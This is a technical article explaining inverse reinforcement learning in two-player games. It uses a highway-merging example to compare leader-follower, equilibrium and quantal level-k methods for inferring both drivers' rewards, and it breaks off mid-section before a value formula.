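# Learning both players' rewards in two-player games without assigning leader and follower roles

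## Inferring rewards from behaviour when two players react to each other

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of statistical methods for inferring what someone wants from what they do. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, a rule that scores how good each situation or action is, and searches for behaviour that earns a high score. IRL starts from recorded behaviour and searches for a reward function under which that behaviour makes sense. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterised all the reward functions for which a given behaviour is optimal. IRL is most useful for tasks that people do easily but struggle to describe as a scoring rule. Driving is a common example, and *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) notes that car makers can collect driving data cheaply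 from their own customers.

Most work on inverse reinforcement learning has dealt with one person in an environment that does not respond to them. In traffic, drivers respond to each other. A driver joining a main road speeds up or holds back depending on what she expects the driver in the next lane to do, and that driver is making a similar guess about her. Any method that learns their rewards from a recording has to model those guesses. Many driving studies did so by deciding in advance which driver leads and which follows. In *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games*, Tian, Tomizuka and Sun (2021) proposed a way to learn both drivers' rewards in a single fit without assigning these roles.

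### One person acting alone

The standard model of a single decision-maker is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states (for a driver, the car's position and speed), a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state after each action, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. An optimal policy maximises the expected value of R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …, where Rₜ is the reward at time step t. Q(s, a) is the expected value of this sum when a person starts in state s, takes action a and acts optimally afterwards.

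A reward function could in principle assign a separate number to every state, which is far too much to learn from a few recordings. Most methods therefore assume that the reward is a weighted sum of a few features. Tian and colleagues use three for drivers:

R = w₁ · progress + w₂ · comfort + w₃ · safety

The method has to learn the reward weights w₁, w₂ and w₃. Each demonstration, a recorded sequence of states and actions, provides evidence about them.

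People rarely behave optimally under any simple reward, so a method that requires optimality will often find no sensible weights. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) instead treats behaviour as noisy. Among the probability distributions over paths that match the demonstrations' average feature totals, it chooses the one with the highest entropy, which assumes nothing beyond that match. When actions have deterministic outcomes, the probability of a path is then proportional to exp(w · f), where w is the vector of reward weights and f is the path's feature totals. The fitting algorithm raises a feature's weight if the demonstrations contain more of that feature than expected under the current weights, and lowers it if they contain less.

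Ziebart and colleagues tried this on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering over 100,000 miles. On trips not used to fit the model, the most likely routes under their model shared about 79% of their distance with the routes the drivers took, compared with 72% for a model that assumed drivers take the fastest route. The road network was fixed, and the model did not include other drivers' decisions.

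A closely related model applies the noise to each action instead of to whole paths:

π(a | s) = exp(λ Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(λ Q(s, a′)), summing over all available actions a′

This is the softmax choice rule, and λ is the rationality coefficient. At λ = 0 the person chooses at random. If one of two actions is worth 1 more than the other, the person takes it 73% of the time at λ = 1 and more than 99% of the time at λ = 5.

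The path version and the action version can assign different probabilities to the same route. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good routes, two of which share their first stretch. The path version gives each route a probability of one third. The action version splits the first choice evenly, so the separate route gets a half and the other two get a quarter each. Later maximum-entropy methods, which Gleave and Toyer describe, keep the action-by-action form but compute Q with a "soft" maximum over future actions, so an action's value reflects the noise in later choices. Tian and colleagues use the action version and define Q with the ordinary maximum, though they smooth that maximum when they compute gradients.

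### Why even one person's reward is ambiguous

Quite different rewards can produce the same behaviour, and more data of the same kind will not distinguish them. For example, if the reward is constant across states, every policy is optimal, so a constant reward is consistent with any behaviour. Ziebart and colleagues make this point with weights that are all zero. The softmax rule removes most of this problem, because under it a person with a constant reward would choose uniformly at random, which real drivers do not do.

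The softmax rule adds another ambiguity, because only the product of λ and Q appears in the formula. Doubling every reward and halving λ leaves each choice probability unchanged, so we can't tell a driver who has strong preferences and chooses carelessly from one who has weak preferences and chooses carefully. Analysts usually fix λ by convention, so its value carries no information about the driver. The ambiguity matters when comparing the size of two drivers' weights, but much less when comparing ratios of weights within one driver.

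The third ambiguity is harder to see. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and change the reward for moving from state s to state s′ as follows:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The person now gains a discounted bonus on reaching each state and loses it on leaving. Over a long path the intermediate terms cancel, and the total changes only by −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. This shift is the same for every course of action from s₀, so the ranking of actions and the softmax probabilities stay the same. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations* that this change, called potential-based shaping, always preserves the optimal policy. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other added term can change the optimal policy in some environment.

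If the reward is built from three fixed features, those features often can't express the shaped version, and the fit may then have a single answer. That answer is unique because of the choice of features, so its accuracy depends on how well they were chosen.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, observe that ambiguity about the reward does no harm if every reward compatible with the data leads to the same result in the intended use. This is often true when predicting behaviour in familiar situations, but may not be in new ones. Gleave and Toyer warn that two rewards can fit the same demonstrations and still imply different actions in states that the demonstrations never reached.

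### Two players

A two-player Markov game extends the single-person model. Both players observe the state and act at the same time, and the next state depends on both actions. The players have reward functions R₁ and R₂, each of which may depend on both players' actions. A demonstration records the state and both players' actions at each step.

In a zero-sum game, R₂ = −R₁, so one player's gain is the other's loss, and learning one reward function also gives the other. In a general-sum game, the rewards may conflict fully, partly, or not at all. Driving is general-sum because two drivers may want the same gap, but neither wants a collision.

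A best response is a strategy that earns a player the highest expected total reward against a given strategy of the opponent. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which each is a best response to the other, so neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. For Markov games, *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2024) requires this to hold from every state. The constant-reward problem also occurs in games. *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues, 2025) points out that if payoffs are the same whatever anyone does, every pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium. Games also add ambiguities that a single person's behaviour does not have.

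A merging game illustrates these definitions. A driver on a ramp wants to join a lane in which another car is travelling. Each driver chooses once, at the same time, whether to Go or Yield. The payoffs are made up for this example, and each cell lists the merging driver's payoff first.

| | Through-lane car: Go | Through-lane car: Yield |
|---|---|---|
| **Merging car: Go** | −6, −6 | 3, 0 |
| **Merging car: Yield** | 0, 3 | −1, −1 |

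Each driver's best response is to go if the other yields, earning 3 rather than −1, and to yield if the other goes, earning 0 rather than −6. The game therefore has two pure Nash equilibria, one in which the merging car goes and the through-lane car yields, and one in which the roles are reversed. The payoffs don't favour either of these. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each driver goes with probability 0.4 and both go in 16% of encounters.

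Nash equilibrium assumes that players never make mistakes. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal Response Equilibria for Normal Form Games*, replaced the exact best response with a noisy one. In the softmax form, a quantal response equilibrium (QRE) is a pair of strategies π₁ and π₂ that satisfy both of these equations at once:

π₁(a) = exp(λ₁ U₁(a, π₂)) / Σ exp(λ₁ U₁(a′, π₂)), summing over player 1's actions a′

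π₂(b) = exp(λ₂ U₂(b, π₁)) / Σ exp(λ₂ U₂(b′, π₁)), summing over player 2's actions b′

Here U₁(a, π₂) is player 1's expected payoff from action a when player 2 follows π₂, and U₂ is the same for player 2. In a game with many steps, U also includes discounted future payoffs. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the zero-sum case, in which the same payoff table appears in both equations with opposite signs. McKelvey and Palfrey showed that QREs approach Nash equilibria as the noise shrinks, though not necessarily every Nash equilibrium can be reached this way.

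In the merging game with λ = 0, both drivers go half the time. With λ = 1 for both, three pairs of strategies satisfy the equations. In the first, each driver goes about 43% of the time. In the second, the merging driver goes 98% of the time and the through-lane driver almost never does. The third is the same with the drivers swapped.

### Why the other driver cannot be left out

Suppose an analyst wants to infer only the merging driver's reward. The driver goes in about 95% of recorded encounters, and the analyst fixes λ at 1. Under the softmax rule, going must then be worth about 3 more to the driver than yielding.

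The value of going depends on q, the probability she gives to the other driver going. If x is her payoff from a clash and her other payoffs are those in the table, the advantage of going is qx + 4(1 − q). If she expects the other driver to go one time in ten, setting this equal to 3 gives x = −6, as in the table. If the analyst assumes she expects it one time in five, the same recordings give x = −1, which would suggest that she hardly minds a clash. If the analyst assumes even odds, x is +2, which would mean that she enjoys clashes. Her behaviour is identical in all three cases, so the differences in her inferred reward come only from the analyst's assumption about her expectations.

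Estimating q by counting how often through-lane drivers went in the recordings assumes that drivers' expectations match those frequencies. The estimate also doesn't apply to situations in which the other driver would act differently. How he would act there depends on his own reward and on what he expects from her.

Tian and colleagues meet the same obstacle in their likelihood, the probability that a candidate pair of weight vectors assigns to the demonstrations. The likelihood contains the joint probability of both drivers' actions at each time step. They note that this is hard to break down into one policy per driver without first specifying how each driver reasons about the other. Even then, each driver's policy generally depends on both drivers' weights, because one driver's best action depends on what the other is likely to do, which depends on what the other wants. Joint reward learning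 therefore estimates both rewards in one fit.

### Roles, positions and three models of the other driver

A car's position is easily confused with its driver's role. Position here means the car's place in the scene, as the merging car or the through-lane car. Role means whether the driver commits first, as the leader, or responds, as the follower. A video recording shows positions but not roles, although an analyst may be inclined to assume that the driver with right of way leads.

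Which driver leads changes the outcome, even when the rewards and positions stay the same. If the merging driver leads in the game above, she commits to Go, the other driver's best reply is to yield, and she gets 3 while he gets 0. If the through-lane driver leads, he gets 3 and she gets 0. Suppose the merging driver led, but an analyst assumed that the through-lane driver did. The analyst sees a leader give up an available payoff of 3, and has to conclude that he cares little about getting ahead.

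Tian and colleagues sort earlier work, and their own, by how it models the other player. In terms of the merging game, each approach is a different way of filling in q:

- **A fixed leader.** The analyst assigns the roles before fitting. The follower treats the leader's move as known, so q is 0 or 1, and the leader counts on the follower's reply.
- **An equilibrium.** Each driver's expectation matches the other's actual strategy, so q is the probability with which the other driver really does go. Nash equilibrium and QRE both work this way.
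- **An inferred reasoning level.** Each driver expects an opponent who thinks one step less far ahead than she does, so q comes from a simpler model of the other driver. The analyst estimates the number of steps from the recording, together with the rewards.

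## Earlier methods: a fixed leader, or an assumed equilibrium

### Leader-follower learning in driving research

The leader-follower approach came into driving research through the problem of planning an autonomous car's path while a human driver reacts to it. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, argued that cars which only predict other drivers and stay out of their way become defensive and hard to read. Their car instead took the human's reaction into account when planning. For example, it would merge in front of a driver to make her slow down, or back up slightly at an intersection so that she would go first. To predict these reactions, they modelled the human as an optimal planner and learned her reward function with IRL.

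In principle the car then has to solve a two-player game every time it plans, which takes a lot of computation. In a later overview, Sadigh (2020), in *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, describes the shortcut: solve the game approximately as a Stackelberg game, the technical name for a game with a leader and a follower. If u_A stands for the car's planned actions and u_H for the human's, the calculation has two steps:

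human's reply: u_H*(u_A) = the u_H that maximises R_H(u_A, u_H)

car's plan: the u_A that maximises R_A(u_A, u_H*(u_A))

In the first line, the human doesn't have to predict the car's actions because she already knows its plan. *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016), a companion paper on probing a driver's attentiveness, explicitly assumes that the human knows the car's actions over the planning horizon in advance. Its driver model came from people in a driving simulator, who shared the road with several autonomous cars on precomputed routes. Taking the other cars' movements as given is reasonable there because those cars could not react to anyone, but in a recording of two people, each can react to the other.

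Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, applied a similar method to real traffic to study whether drivers care about the inconvenience they cause to others. They used 153 left lane changes on Interstate 80 near Emeryville, California, taken from NGSIM, a set of camera recordings of American highways. They fitted the maximum-entropy path model to 100 of these lane changes, using costs (rewards with the sign reversed) in place of rewards, and kept the other 53 for testing.

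The cost depends on both cars' actions. To turn this cost into a probability, the fit compares the recorded trajectory with others the same driver could have taken, keeping the second car's actions as recorded. In effect, this assumes the driver knows what the other car will do and expects it to do the same whatever she does.

Sun and colleagues ran the fit twice, first with features for speed, comfort, distance to the target lane and safety, and then with a courtesy feature added. The courtesy feature measures how much the lane change lowers the other driver's reward compared with a more favourable alternative for that driver. With courtesy included, the simulated lane changes were closer to the human ones in the test set and left more room for the car behind.

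The learned weights also changed a great deal. With the weight on reaching the target lane at 1 in both fits, the weight on keeping to the speed limit fell from about 20,800 to 196, and the weight on avoiding jerky acceleration rose from 580 to 67,000. Adding one feature about the other driver changed these two weights about a hundredfold, although the recordings, the features' units and the fitting method stayed the same. It is therefore hard to read either set of weights as a measurement of what these drivers cared about, even though the second set predicts better.

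Sun, Zhan and Tomizuka (2018), in *Probabilistic Prediction of Interactive Driving Behavior via Hierarchical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used different subsets of features for different situations and decisions. They reasoned that drivers with the right of way would most likely care less about courtesy than drivers without it. That may well be true, but an analyst who leaves courtesy out of the model for drivers in one position can't learn from the recordings whether those drivers are courteous.

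### How a wrong role becomes a wrong reward

Tian and colleagues make three objections to these methods. The methods fit each driver's reward separately, without requiring the two rewards to explain the interaction together. Each fit also gives the driver access to the other driver's true trajectory. Finally, the analyst has to choose the demonstrations carefully, because encounters that do not match the assigned roles will bias the result.

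The merging game from the previous section shows how large this bias can be. Each driver gets 3 for taking the gap, 0 for letting the other take it, −6 if both go and −1 if both yield. Suppose the merging driver leads in every recorded encounter and both drivers follow the softmax rule with λ = 1. Going is worth about 3 more to her than yielding, so she goes about 95% of the time, and the through-lane driver almost always yields when she goes.

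An analyst who correctly makes her the leader recovers a payoff of about 3 for taking the gap. A second analyst wrongly makes the through-lane driver the leader. Because that driver goes in only about 5% of encounters, the softmax rule implies that taking the gap is worth about −3 to him, when his true payoff is +3.

Suppose the merging driver leads in half of the recordings and the through-lane driver leads in the other half. The through-lane driver then goes about half the time, and the second analyst's estimate becomes 0, as if that driver had no interest in the gap. A different mixture of leaders would give a different estimate. The selection of demonstrations therefore matters a great deal, and selecting them well requires already knowing who led.

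Assuming that a driver knows the other's move causes a different error, even when nobody leads. Suppose each driver chooses without seeing the other's choice, and they play the quantal response equilibrium of this game in which each goes about 43% of the time. The merging driver then goes about 43% of the time whether the other driver goes or yields. An analyst who assumes that she knew his move will conclude that going is worth about 0.3 less to her than yielding in both cases, and therefore that his move doesn't matter to her. In fact, going is worth 6 less than yielding when he goes and 4 more when he yields.

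Real encounters last several seconds and drivers watch each other, so the error will usually be smaller than this. The error arises because the fit treats the other car's whole path as known to the driver, who has only seen the part already driven.

The fixed-leader assumption is easier to defend in its original use, planning. An autonomous car that commits early and visibly may really be the leader, and Sadigh and colleagues' user study suggested that their car could produce the reactions it planned for. The assumption matters more when a recording is used to infer what two people want, because any error in it directly affects the inferred rewards.

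### Inferring the leader

One remedy is to estimate who leads, as Khan and Fridovich-Keil (2024) do with the Stackelberg Leadership Filter in *Leadership Inference for Multi-Agent Interactions*. They first developed an algorithm that approximately solves two-player leader-follower games with nonlinear motion and non-quadratic costs. The filter compares the observed movements with the solutions under each possible leader, and updates the probability that each player leads as the encounter unfolds. In simulated driving, its estimates matched what one would expect from the right of way.

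In the merging game, the same idea requires only Bayes' rule. The probability that the merging driver goes and the other driver yields is about 95% if she leads and about 5% if he leads. If both were equally likely to lead beforehand, seeing this outcome once makes it about 95% likely that she led.

However, the analyst has to know both players' payoffs to solve the game under each possible leader. Suppose instead that the through-lane driver's payoff for taking the gap is unknown. If he led and that payoff is −3, the same outcome has a probability of about 94%. Two explanations therefore fit the recordings almost equally well: either she led and he wanted the gap, or he led and did not want it. Running a leadership filter before leader-follower IRL does not solve this problem, because the filter requires the rewards to infer the roles that IRL uses to infer the rewards.

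Planning research has also moved away from fixed roles. *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* (He, Dong and Li, 2025) uses a leader-follower game with adaptable roles to predict a human driver's intentions, and tests it in a simulated intersection. In *Active Inverse Learning in Stackelberg Trajectory Games* (2023), the leader learns about the follower by deliberately choosing movements that would draw different responses from followers with different cost functions.

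### Joint learning in zero-sum games

The equilibrium approach does not assign leader and follower roles. The analyst assumes that each player's strategy is an exact or noisy best response to the other's, and looks for rewards that would make this true of the observed strategies. This is easiest in zero-sum games, where there is only one reward function to learn and each player's expected payoff is the same in every equilibrium.

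*Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Zero-sum Games* (Lin, Beling and Cogill, 2014) presents a Bayesian method for learning rewards in zero-sum games. The observer knows the transition rule, the discount factor and both players' complete policies, meaning the probability of every action in every state. The method assumes that the players follow a minimax pair of policies, in which each player secures the best result possible against an opponent who wants the opposite. In a zero-sum game, this is a Nash equilibrium. The method also assumes that the true reward has only one such pair.

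Let V(s) be the value of the game to player 1 in state s, and let Q(s, a, b) be the value when the players choose actions a and b there and then follow the observed policies. The policies are minimax exactly when two conditions hold in every state:

- against player 2's observed policy, none of player 1's actions is worth more than V(s) to player 1;
- against player 1's observed policy, none of player 2's actions brings player 1's value below V(s).

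With the policies fixed, V and Q are both linear in the reward vector r, the list of rewards for all states and action pairs. The two conditions therefore become a set of linear inequalities in r. Many reward vectors satisfy them, and Lin and colleagues choose between these with a Gaussian prior, a bell-shaped distribution that describes what the observer believes about the rewards beforehand. Its mean μ is a best guess at each reward, and its covariance matrix Σ describes which rewards are likely to rise and fall together. The estimate solves a quadratic programme, a standard type of optimisation problem:

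minimise ½ (r − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (r − μ), subject to the linear inequalities

The method picks the reward vector closest to the prior guess among those that make the observed policies minimax, with distance measured according to Σ.

A penalty kick shows how much the estimated rewards can depend on the prior. Suppose the kicker shoots left or right, the goalkeeper dives left or right, and both choose each side half the time. For this to be minimax, the kicker's payoff must be the same for both of the goalkeeper's correct guesses, and the same for both of his wrong guesses. The inequalities require nothing else, so the kicker could prefer a wrong guess, prefer a correct one, or not care. Only the prior can provide information about which player prefers which outcome. If the prior mean is zero for every outcome, the estimate is too, because zero rewards satisfy all the inequalities.

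Lin and colleagues tested the method on a simplified soccer game with 800 states. Two players move on a grid of four rows and five columns. A player can stand still or move one square, and the player with the ball can also shoot, with a chance of success that depends on the square. When both players land on the same square, the ball may change hands. The "observed" policies were exact solutions computed from the true rewards. The observer had to work out where the goals were and how likely a shot was to succeed from each square.

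The experiments combined each of three prior means with each of two covariance matrices. The weak mean rewarded a player for having the ball, the medium mean placed each goal somewhere along the correct end of the field, and the strong mean placed it in the correct squares. The weak matrix treated all rewards as independent. The strong matrix encoded the facts that a shot's chance of success depends only on where the shooter stands and that all actions other than shooting earn the same reward in a given state.

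The table gives the typical error in the inferred shot probabilities and the percentage of games won by a new player who used the learned rewards against an opponent who knew the true ones. The chance of the ball changing hands in these games was different from that in the game the observer had watched. The percentages exclude games without a winner.

| Prior mean | Error, weak covariance | Error, strong covariance | Wins, weak covariance | Wins, strong covariance |
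|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.0% | 49.6% |
| Medium | 0.22 | 0.04 | 37.6% | 49.7% |
| Strong | 0.21 | 0.03 | 37.6% | 49.2% |

A player who knew the true rewards won 50% of these games, and one who moved at random won 23%. A player using the rewards learned with the weakest prior did much worse than the random player. The prior's covariance mattered more than its mean. A poor mean with the right covariance structure gave an error of 0.07, while a good mean without that structure gave 0.21. This is probably because the structure lets evidence from one state inform estimates for many others. For example, if shot success depends only on the shooter's square, anything learned about a shot from that square applies wherever the opponent is.

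The strong covariance was guaranteed to be correct, though, because the experimenters had designed the game. Someone studying drivers would have to guess which rewards go together, and the experiment did not test what happens when that guess is wrong.

Lin and colleagues also found larger errors in the inferred probabilities of scoring when players rarely lose the ball, because dribbling to the goal is then fairly safe. With a 20% chance of losing the ball at each meeting, a player gets it across the field at least 41% of the time, so she never shoots from squares where a shot succeeds only 10% or 30% of the time. Her policy therefore gives little information about the value of those shots. Similarly, a driver's policy would give little information about the value of a risky merge that she never attempts.

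The method's largest practical limitation is that it needs complete policies. Equilibrium strategies in games are often mixed, and Lin and colleagues note that an observer who sees only a finite number of actions cannot recover a mixed strategy exactly. A traffic recording, for example, shows only one trajectory per driver, and the same two drivers may never meet again.

### General-sum games and the choice of equilibrium

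In a general-sum game, different equilibria can give the players very different payoffs. Lin and colleagues point out that the observer must therefore assume how the players select an equilibrium, and that this assumption affects the rewards the method recovers. One assumption they suggest is that players choose at random among the equilibria.

*Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Certain General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lin, Adams and Beling, 2019) addresses the general-sum case. It again starts from complete policies, and assumes that the observer also knows which of five solution concepts the players follow. In one, the players cooperate to maximise their total payoff. In two others, they play the Nash equilibrium or the correlated equilibrium with the largest total payoff, where a correlated equilibrium lets players coordinate through a shared signal such as a traffic light.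 The last two are a coordination equilibrium, in which both players get their highest possible payoff, and an adversarial equilibrium, in which neither player would be hurt if the other changed strategy. Each concept leads to its own optimisation problem, and the paper tests the methods on small grid-world games.

These rules do not select a single equilibrium in the merging game. Its two pure equilibria both have a total payoff of 3, so choosing the larger total leaves a tie. The game has no coordination equilibrium, because the drivers cannot both take the gap, and it has no adversarial equilibrium.

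In *A Bayesian Framework for Nash Equilibrium Inference in Human-Robot Parallel Play*, Bansal, Xu and colleagues (2020) studied people and robots with separate goals in a shared workspace. They found that these tasks had several equilibria in which neither side could do better without making the other worse off. They hypothesised that people choose among these equilibria according to social norms and personality, and their robot inferred the person's choice from their behaviour during the task. In the merging game, this is almost the same problem as inferring the leader, since each pure equilibrium is also the outcome when one of the drivers leads. An equilibrium method may therefore still have to work out who gives way, even though it doesn't name a leader.

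Yu, Song and Ermon (2019), in *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used a noisy equilibrium that handles this differently. In their logistic best-response model, imagine that the players revise their intended actions in turn before anyone moves. Each revision is a softmax response to the other's current intention:

P(a | b, s) = exp(λ Q₁(s, a, b)) / Σ exp(λ Q₁(s, a′, b)), summing over player 1's actions a′

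Player 2 revises by the same rule, using Q₂. After many revisions, the pair of intentions settles into a stable probability distribution, which is the model's prediction. In the merging game with λ = 1, the merging driver goes and the other yields with probability about 49.5%, the reverse happens with the same probability, and both yield about 1% of the time. Both go in roughly one encounter in 800. In the quantal response equilibrium where each driver goes 43% of the time, both go in about 18% of encounters, because the two choices are independent. The logistic best-response model therefore allows drivers to coordinate without fixing in advance who goes first.

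This method needs sampled trajectories and an environment in which to generate new behaviour, but not complete policies or a formula for the transition rule. For each player, it trains a discriminator, a neural network that learns to distinguish recorded behaviour from behaviour generated by the current policies. Each discriminator is built so that a reward estimate can be read from it. The method alternates between training the discriminators and training the policies on the estimated rewards. The underlying estimate scores each player's action given the other players' recorded actions at the same moment. This resembles the leader-follower fits and is justified only if players coordinate in the way the model describes. If they choose independently, as in the 43% example, the method would make the same mistake.

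### Separate fits that respect the equilibrium, and other formulations

Fitting the players one at a time can work if they are in equilibrium. *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues, 2021) makes this assumption to reduce a game with N players to N single-player problems. In a Nash equilibrium, each player optimally solves the ordinary decision problem they face when everyone else's policy stays fixed. The analyst therefore observes how all the players behave and runs single-player IRL for each one, treating the others' behaviour as part of the environment.

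Fu and colleagues fix the other player's policy, while the driving studies, which used leader-follower IRL, fixed the trajectory that the other player happened to take. In the 43% example, suppose the analyst knows every payoff except the one for a clash. Treating the other driver as someone who goes 43% of the time gives the correct clash payoff of −6. Treating his actual move as known made a clash look only 0.3 worse than yielding.

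Fu and colleagues also report that rewards learned this way, without further structure, tended to produce undesirable behaviour when the players met different opponents. Each reward only has to explain the player's behaviour against the opponents in the data, so it can describe a good response to those opponents without capturing what the player wants. This is a serious concern for driving, where a reward is useful mainly if it still holds when the other driver is someone new.

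The adversarial formulation of Goktas and colleagues works with both players at once. The observer has the players' behaviour, either its average or samples of it, and a family of payoff functions with unknown parameters θ. For observed strategies π₁ and π₂, the objective for two players is:

minimise over θ, maximise over alternatives b₁ and b₂:

[U₁(b₁, π₂; θ) − U₁(π₁, π₂; θ)] + [U₂(π₁, b₂; θ) − U₂(π₁, π₂; θ)]

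Each bracket is what a player could gain if only that player switched strategy. The maximisation finds the switches that gain the most, and the minimisation chooses payoffs to make even those unprofitable. The result is zero exactly when the observed behaviour is an equilibrium under θ. This formulation avoids computing an equilibrium for every candidate θ, and Goktas and colleagues give algorithms that run in polynomial time under their conditions. They also applied a version of the approach to Spanish electricity prices, which it predicted better than ARIMA, a standard time-series method. The objective is also zero when payoffs are constant, so a low value does not by itself show that the payoffs are right.

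Cars move continuously, and dividing their positions and speeds into a grid quickly produces too many states. *General-Sum Multi-Agent Continuous Inverse Optimal Control* (Neumeyer, Oliehoek and Gavrila, 2021) presents a method that works with continuous movements directly. The method infers rewards from recorded trajectories, assuming that each agent has its own reward and acts with some noise. It does not run reinforcement learning inside the fitting loop, which saves much of the computation. In experiments with two interacting agents, it recovered the true rewards accurately.

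### Whether people play equilibria

Tian and colleagues object to assuming an equilibrium. They argue that people rarely play equilibria, and cite experiments in which behaviour departs from them systematically. Computing an equilibrium would require each driver to reason without limit about what the other expects, and to trust that the other is doing the same.

Assuming a quantal response equilibrium is a reasonable way to allow for players' mistakes if those mistakes are random. But each player in this equilibrium still responds to the other's actual strategy, so their expectations about each other are correct on average.

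Allowing for noise in a player's choices cannot make up for her wrong expectations about the other player. Suppose that through-lane drivers go 43% of the time, but a merging driver believes they go only 20% of the time. With the payoffs above and λ = 1, going looks 2 points better to her than yielding, so she goes about 88% of the time. But yielding is slightly better against drivers who go 43% of the time. An analyst who assumes her expectations are correct and uses the true payoffs will therefore predict that she goes less than half the time, whatever positive value of λ he chooses. He can fit her behaviour only by changing the payoffs, which leads him to conclude that she is reckless when she is actually too optimistic about other drivers.

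People can reach an equilibrium without the endless reasoning, because they can also form accurate expectations through practice. An experienced driver on familiar roads has merged thousands of times and may have a good sense of how often others give way. That seems less plausible for a new driver, a visitor from a country with different driving habits, or anyone meeting an autonomous car for the first time.

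## Learning both rewards while inferring how deeply each player reasons

Modeling a driver who has wrong expectations about others requires specifying those expectations. Tian and colleagues use level-k reasoning, a model from experimental economics in which each person expects others to reason one step less deeply than she does. Their algorithm computes how a driver at each level would act under candidate rewards and estimates each driver's level from a recording. It then adjusts both drivers' rewards to make the recorded actions more probable.

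### Levels of reasoning

A level-0 player follows a simple rule that the analyst chooses, without reasoning about the other player. A level-1 player responds as if the opponent were level-0, a level-2 player responds as if the opponent were level-1, and so on. Tian and colleagues use quantal level-k reasoning, a version in which each response is a softmax choice instead of an exact best response. The analyst computes the levels in order from 0 upwards, so they don't have to solve for an equilibrium or choose between several.

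Quantal level-k, which Stahl and Wilson proposed in 1994, has predicted people's choices well in laboratory games. *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* (Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2013) compared it with four other behavioural models and with Nash equilibrium on ten sets of two-player experiments. Quantal level-k gave the best predictions of choices that had not been used for fitting. Fitted to the pooled data, it placed about 32% of players at level 0, 42% at level 1 and 26% at level 2. People seem to differ in how far they reason, though a single choice in a laboratory has little in common with a merge in which two drivers watch each other for several seconds.

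The merging game shows what the levels do. With the payoffs used so far, going is worth 4 − 10q more than yielding to a driver who thinks the other will go with probability q. Suppose that λ = 1 and that a level-0 driver chooses at random:

- A level-1 driver expects q = 0.5. Going is worth 1 less than yielding, so she goes with probability 0.27.
- A level-2 driver expects q = 0.27. Going is worth 1.3 more than yielding, so she goes with probability 0.79.

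The two drivers have the same rewards and λ. They differ only in what they expect the other car to do, and this makes one of them go almost three times as often as the other. The next table gives the outcomes when drivers at these levels meet.

| Merging driver | Through-lane driver | Only merging driver goes | Only through-lane driver goes | Both go | Both yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Level 1 | 20% | 20% | 7% | 53% |
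| Level 2 | Level 1 | 58% | 6% | 21% | 16% |
| Level 2 | Level 2 | 17% | 17% | 62% | 5% |

In the second row, the merging driver appears to lead. If the through-lane driver were at level 2 instead, he would appear to lead, even with the same rewards and positions. The apparent leader can therefore change from one recording to another as the levels change, which a method with fixed roles does not allow.

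Tian and colleagues call k an "intelligence level", but a higher level does not mean better driving. Two level-2 drivers each expect the other to give way, and they clash in 62% of encounters. Further reasoning does not bring the drivers to the symmetric equilibrium, in which each goes 43% of the time. A level-3 driver goes 2% of the time, a level-4 driver goes 98% of the time, and higher levels continue to alternate. When a high-level driver meets one who is a level below, the pair behaves almost exactly as in one of the game's two asymmetric quantal response equilibria.

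### The level-0 rule

Every higher level of reasoning depends on how level-0 players are assumed to behave. *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games* (2016) makes this point about a closely related model, where the analyst must specify level-0 behaviour before using the model, and this choice affects the predictions for everyone who responds to that behaviour.

Studies of laboratory games usually assume that a level-0 player chooses at random. In their simulations, Tian and colleagues instead have the level-0 player maximise her immediate reward and treat the other player as a stationary object. *Bounded Risk-Sensitive Markov Games* (Tian, Sun and Tomizuka, 2020), by the same three researchers, presents a closely related algorithm that also models attitudes to risk. There, the level-0 player is a follower who accommodates the other player's next move.

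The table applies all three rules to the merging game, with softmax choices and λ = 1. It leaves out the risk model and counts a stationary car as yielding.

| Level-0 rule | Level 1 goes | Level 2 goes |
|---|---|---|
| Choose at random | 27% | 79% |
| Treat the other car as stationary | 0.3% | 98% |
| Follow the other car's move | 95% | 0.4% |

Under the first two rules, level 1 is cautious and level 2 is assertive. The third rule reverses this. The simulations in *Bounded Risk-Sensitive Markov Games* show the same pattern. Two level-1 players who each expected the other to give way reached their exits without a collision or deadlock least often, while a level-1 player paired with a level-2 player did so most often. Interpreting a statement such as "this driver reasons at level 2" therefore requires knowing the level-0 rule.

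The third rule also brings back part of the leader-follower model. A level-1 driver who expects a follower plans exactly as a leader would, so her 95% matches the leader's figure in this game. The analyst doesn't specify which driver reasons this way, but the definition of level 1 still includes the idea of a leader.

### From one choice to a whole encounter

A real merge takes many decisions, so a level-k driver has to consider the future as well as the next moment. If b is the other driver's action and s′ the state that results, the value of action a to a level-k driver in state s is:

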